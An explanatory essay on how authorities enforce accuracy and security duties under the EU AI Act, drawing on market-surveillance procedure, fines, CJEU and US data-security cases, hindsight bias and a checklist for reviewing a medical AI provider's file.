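Suppose several applicants complain that a recruitment system rejects qualified people over 55. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the provider must give the authority full access to whatever documentation and training, validation and test data the authority needs. The authority can also ask for a remote connection and run its own tests, for instance by submitting 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the date of birth. General EU market surveillance law also lets the authority acquire a product under a cover identity. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and the other evidence has proved insufficient. Using the other evidence first makes sense for AI, because the code of a trained model reveals little about whom it rejects.

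The main procedure, set out in Article 79 of the EU AI Act, starts when an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk. EU product law defines this as potential harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose. The authority then checks the system against all the Act's requirements, so after a complaint about age it could also find weak cybersecurity. If the system fails, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if the law on that product sets a shorter limit.

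Fifteen working days is too short to retrain most models and test them on fresh cases. The provider will usually have to switch off the faulty function, narrow the intended purpose or suspend sales, and repair the model later. A provider that has kept an earlier version with good test results could return to it within a day.

The correction must cover every affected system on the EU market. If the company does not act, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must then take suitable measures. If somebody objects in time, the Commission decides. One national authority can therefore determine for the whole EU that a product is not accurate enough. The authority must also state in its notice whether the fault lies partly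 in a harmonised standard, because the provider may have correctly followed a flawed standard.

A different authority may be responsible for some systems. The authority for medical devices would normally handle the mole system, using the procedure in medical device law if it offers equivalent protection. Equivalence is easy to accept for missed cancers in general but more doubtful if the complaint is that the system discriminates against patients with dark skin, because the device procedure is mainly about health and safety.

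Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would normally supervise a recruitment assistant from such a company, while a national authority would supervise a competitor's assistant built on the same model. The two authorities could disagree on how many qualified applicants such an assistant may reject.

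### A compliant system that still presents a risk

Article 82 lets an authority act even if a high-risk system meets every requirement. According to the wording in RGPD's *Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, the authority must require the company to remove a remaining risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests.

A system can comply and still present such a risk, even though Article 9 requires the provider to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, because the provider judges that risk only for its own product and with the knowledge it has. For example, a recruitment system might mark down applicants who have spent two years out of work. If one employer uses it, the effect might be small and defensible. If most large employers in a region buy it, the same people are rejected everywhere, and their exclusion from work becomes a serious harm that no single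 test would have shown.

A finding under Article 82 does not establish that the provider broke Article 15, so it gives no ground for a fine under that article. The authority can therefore deal with an unforeseeable danger without finding that the provider was careless. This leaves providers with less certainty, because following a cited standard helps them prove that they complied but does not guarantee that they can go on selling the product unchanged.

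### What a fine depends on

A provider's obligations under Article 16 include making sure that its system meets Article 15. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* gives a maximum fine for breaching these obligations of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. If the mole company is that size and has a turnover of €40 million, its maximum is €1.2 million. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is a separate breach, with a maximum of €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

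These are maximum fines, and most of the argument will be about how far below them a fine should be. Penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, and member states must consider whether a smaller firm can survive them. Article 99 also requires authorities to consider the seriousness and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, what the company did to limit the harm, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. A company can challenge a fine in court, and in some countries a court imposes the fine itself, which the text reproduced by DATUREX allows.

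### What the Court of Justice made of "appropriate" security

The closest European guide to the wording of Article 15 is in data protection law. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that control personal data to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes the ruling of 14 December 2023 on Bulgaria's tax agency as the first EU judgment specifically on those requirements.

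In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the agency's computers and published personal data. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One of them claimed 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice how to judge such a case.

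In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach by outsiders does not by itself prove that security was inappropriate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and does not claim to eliminate it. It also lets an organisation prove that its measures were suitable, which would be pointless if every successful attack proved that they were not.

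The judges were stricter about what the organisation has to show. A national court must first identify the risks, with their likelihood and severity, and then decide whether the measures suited those risks. It has to examine what the measures were, how staff applied them and what effect they had in practice, not just what the organisation intended. The organisation has some discretion, but the court must be able to check the organisation's assessment.

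The Court also placed the burden of proof on the organisation in claims for compensation. A patient or taxpayer can hardly know how the organisation's servers work, so the right to compensation would be of little use if they had to prove that the security was inadequate. The organisation cannot escape liability merely because criminals carried out the attack. It must prove that it was in no way responsible for what caused the damage.

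A recent review by an independent authority may make a new expert report unnecessary. An expert's report is also not enough by itself, because a judge who automatically accepted its conclusion would be leaving the decision to the expert. For the mole company, this suggests that a certificate from a notified body would be good evidence, but a court could still ask its own questions.

Later rulings have taken the same approach. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (January 2024), shop staff handed a customer's appliance and paperwork to the wrong person. The Court held that this mistake alone did not prove the shop's measures inappropriate. In *juris* (April 2024), it held that a company cannot avoid liability simply by blaming an employee who ignored instructions. In an October 2024 ruling on Bulgaria's company register, it held that a supervisory authority's opinion did not by itself free the register's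 operator from liability.

Judges cannot apply all of this GDPR reasoning to Article 15 of the AI Act. The GDPR expressly lists the cost of measures among the factors to consider, whereas Article 8 of the AI Act does not. The ruling on the burden of proof also concerned compensation, which claimants must seek under other laws because the AI Act does not provide it. An authority that wants to fine a company will normally have to prove the breach. But Article 16 requires providers to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, and a company without documentation would struggle to do that even if its system worked well.

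A system can miss one melanoma and still reach its appropriate level, and a well-written testing policy is not enough to show that it has done so.

### The American order that was too vague

LabMD was an American laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Its billing manager's computer had LimeWire, a file-sharing program, installed against company policy, and the program exposed a file of patients' personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, decided that LabMD's failure to provide reasonable security was an unfair business practice. It ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data.

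In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FTC's order against LabMD. The court imagined a dispute in which the FTC complains that LabMD has not installed measure x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them. If the judge orders x anyway and it proves insufficient, the FTC can return for y and then for z, until the court is in effect managing the company. The court considered such an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" unenforceable, given penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation or each day of a continuing one.

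The court ruled only on the order, and assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice. It did not decide that a duty of reasonable security is itself too vague, though people sometimes cite the case as proof of this. The court also suggested an order that would have been easy to enforce, requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

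Commentators disagreed about how much the ruling damaged the FTC. Hartzog (2018), writing with Daniel Solove, called it narrow and "far from crippling". Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, thought it cast doubt on existing FTC orders and on the agency's ability to develop the concept of reasonable security case by case. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* pointed out that the court had not discussed "fencing-in", the doctrine that lets the FTC prohibit more than the exact conduct that broke the law.

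The narrow reading has proved more accurate. The FTC continued to bring cases about unreasonable security but changed its orders, much as Luib suggested in 2018 in *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific in its Data-Security Orders*. In January 2020 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote that the agency's 2019 orders were more specific, requiring measures such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. In 2021 the agency rewrote its security rule for certain financial companies to name measures such as multi-factor authentication.

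European authorities should learn from the case, although it binds no one in Europe. An order to "bring accuracy to an appropriate level" would give the mole company no more guidance than the Act already does, and the parties would repeat the same argument when the company returned with a new version. A better order would prohibit the use of phone photographs until the system has passed a test on at least 200 melanomas photographed by phone, with a lower confidence bound of 85 per cent. The authority would then have to set and defend the number that the legislators left out, though only for one company.

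### Whether a fine can rest on an open standard

The mole company might accept such an order for the future but still object to a fine for the past. Suppose it chose a sensitivity of 90 per cent, and an authority later decides that the appropriate level was 95 per cent. The Act gave no figure, and another notified body might have approved 90 per cent. The company would learn what the law required only when it was fined. The EU law principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to know their obligations and act accordingly, and it matters most when the state wants to punish someone.

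European courts tolerate more open-ended wording than this argument assumes. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacists could sell argued that the legal definition of a medicine was unclear. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against him, reasoning that many laws are vague in borderline cases and that professionals can be expected to take advice and to take special care over the risks of their business. An American appeals court took a similar view in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about a hotel group that had been hacked three times. The court reasoned that the company could have weighed the costs and benefits of better security, and that after the second attack it had little reason to think its security was adequate.

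These cases show that a legislature may write an open rule, but not every fine under such a rule is necessarily fair. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that an authority can impose a GDPR fine only if the organisation broke the rules intentionally or negligently. An organisation cannot plead ignorance if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. Article 99 of the AI Act lists intent and negligence only as factors to consider, but a court could well apply the same condition to fines under the Act.

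Proportionality helps to separate the cases. Suppose dermatologists find 82 per cent of melanomas, the best rival product finds 95, and three companies sell comparable systems:

| Company | Sensitivity | Reasons in its file | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Compared the alternatives and explained its choice before testing | An order to improve, if one is necessary, but no fine |
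| B | 90% | None | A fine for the missing risk management and documentation |
| C | 60%, replacing dermatologists | A long document | Withdrawal, and a fine under Article 15 itself |

The objection is convincing for company A, because competent people could disagree about 90 and 95 per cent. It fails for company C, which did not need an exact figure to know that it was replacing doctors with something much worse. Company B is the hardest case. It reached 90 per cent by luck, and a company that never asks what level is good enough might release the next version at 70. A fine may still look like a punishment for poor paperwork, because B's patients are as well protected as A's.

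Relying on written reasons favours companies that can pay people to write them. It could also lead authorities to accept long documentation in place of a good system. The Court of Justice's insistence on practical effects is the best protection against that, which is why company C's long document should not help its case.

Legislators kept the wording open when they amended the Act in 2026. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban can apply even to a system with a different purpose if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The amendment doesn't define "sufficiently unlikely" with a number, although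 the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. According to the European Parliament, the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, a year before Article 15 applies to anyone. The first rulings on how much safety is enough under the AI Act may therefore concern image generators.

### Judging with hindsight

An authority usually investigates because something has gone wrong, and people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who judged before any flood thought one too unlikely to justify the expense. Among others who were told that a flood had happened, a majority found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

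Similarly, an expert who knows that a patient died of melanoma may see warning signs in the photograph because she knows the outcome. If she examines only the 20 melanomas that the mole system missed, she sees only failures, although the system found the other 180. A fairer test would mix those 20 photographs with several hundred others and show them to dermatologists who do not know the outcomes.

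Searching the data after an accident creates another trap. Suppose an investigator compares results for 40 different groups, such as patients of a certain age or users of a certain camera. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of showing a problem that does not exist, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

A pattern found in this way is a good reason to run a new test on fresh cases, but it is poor evidence that the provider should have noticed the problem before release.

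Advocate General Pitruzzella advised the Court of Justice in the Bulgarian case. According to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties*, he took "state of the art" to limit the required technology to what was reasonably possible when the organisation put its measures in place. The judges followed much of his opinion but, as European Law Blog (2024) observes, reasoned more cautiously. Their judgment does not repeat his point about timing, so that point is persuasive but not binding.

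His rule also needs adjusting for AI, because Article 15 applies throughout a system's lifecycle. Suppose a cheap, reliable detector for blurred photographs became standard practice a year after the mole company released its system. Nobody should blame the company for releasing the system without one, but the release date would no longer excuse the company if it still hadn't added one two years later.

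Hindsight is harmful only when judging blame. When an authority decides whether a system may stay on the market, it should use everything it now knows, because future patients will face the actual risk. A fine should depend only on what a competent provider could have known at the time. Separating the two decisions, ideally by giving them to different people, would let the authority act quickly on the danger and take longer to decide the penalty.

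### Questions for a provider's file

A reviewer can establish most of what matters by asking the questions below. Each answer on the right would be very hard to defend.

| Question | An answer that would sink the file |
|---|---|
| What does your accuracy figure measure? | "95 per cent accurate", with no count of melanomas found and missed |
| When did you set the threshold, and who approved it? | A document dated the day after the test results |
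| Why this threshold and not a higher one? | "That is what the system scored" |
| Which improvements did you reject? | No list, or a refusal to spend €50,000 on a check that would have prevented far greater harm |
| Which group of patients gets the worst results? | "We did not record skin tone" |
| Which faults and attacks did you test? | Clear photographs only, and attacks older than the defence |
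| Which requirements does your standard cover? | "We follow EN 18286", which covers quality management and not accuracy |
| Is the version you tested the one that clinics use? | A test report for version 2, while clinics run version 4 |
| Do staff follow the measures you describe? | A rule that every training diagnosis needs a biopsy, and 400 diagnoses without one |
| What have you learned since release? | "We have received no complaints" |
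| Did anyone warn you about this failure? | An email from a clinic six months earlier, with no reply |

The last answer, that the provider ignored a warning, is probably the worst. It means the provider knew of the danger while it could still have prevented the harm, so it cannot complain of being judged in hindsight. A missing test is less serious because it may reflect a judgement that competent people could share.

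Reviewers should take care not to penalise companies for documenting their systems' weaknesses. Suppose one company records a sensitivity of 78 per cent on blurred photographs, what it did about the problem and what remains unsolved, while another doesn't mention blur in its file. The first file will contain more damaging statements. If authorities treat those statements as admissions of fault, lawyers will advise the next company not to run the test. The reviewer should ask the second company for its results on blurred photographs and, if it has none, treat that as the more serious failing.
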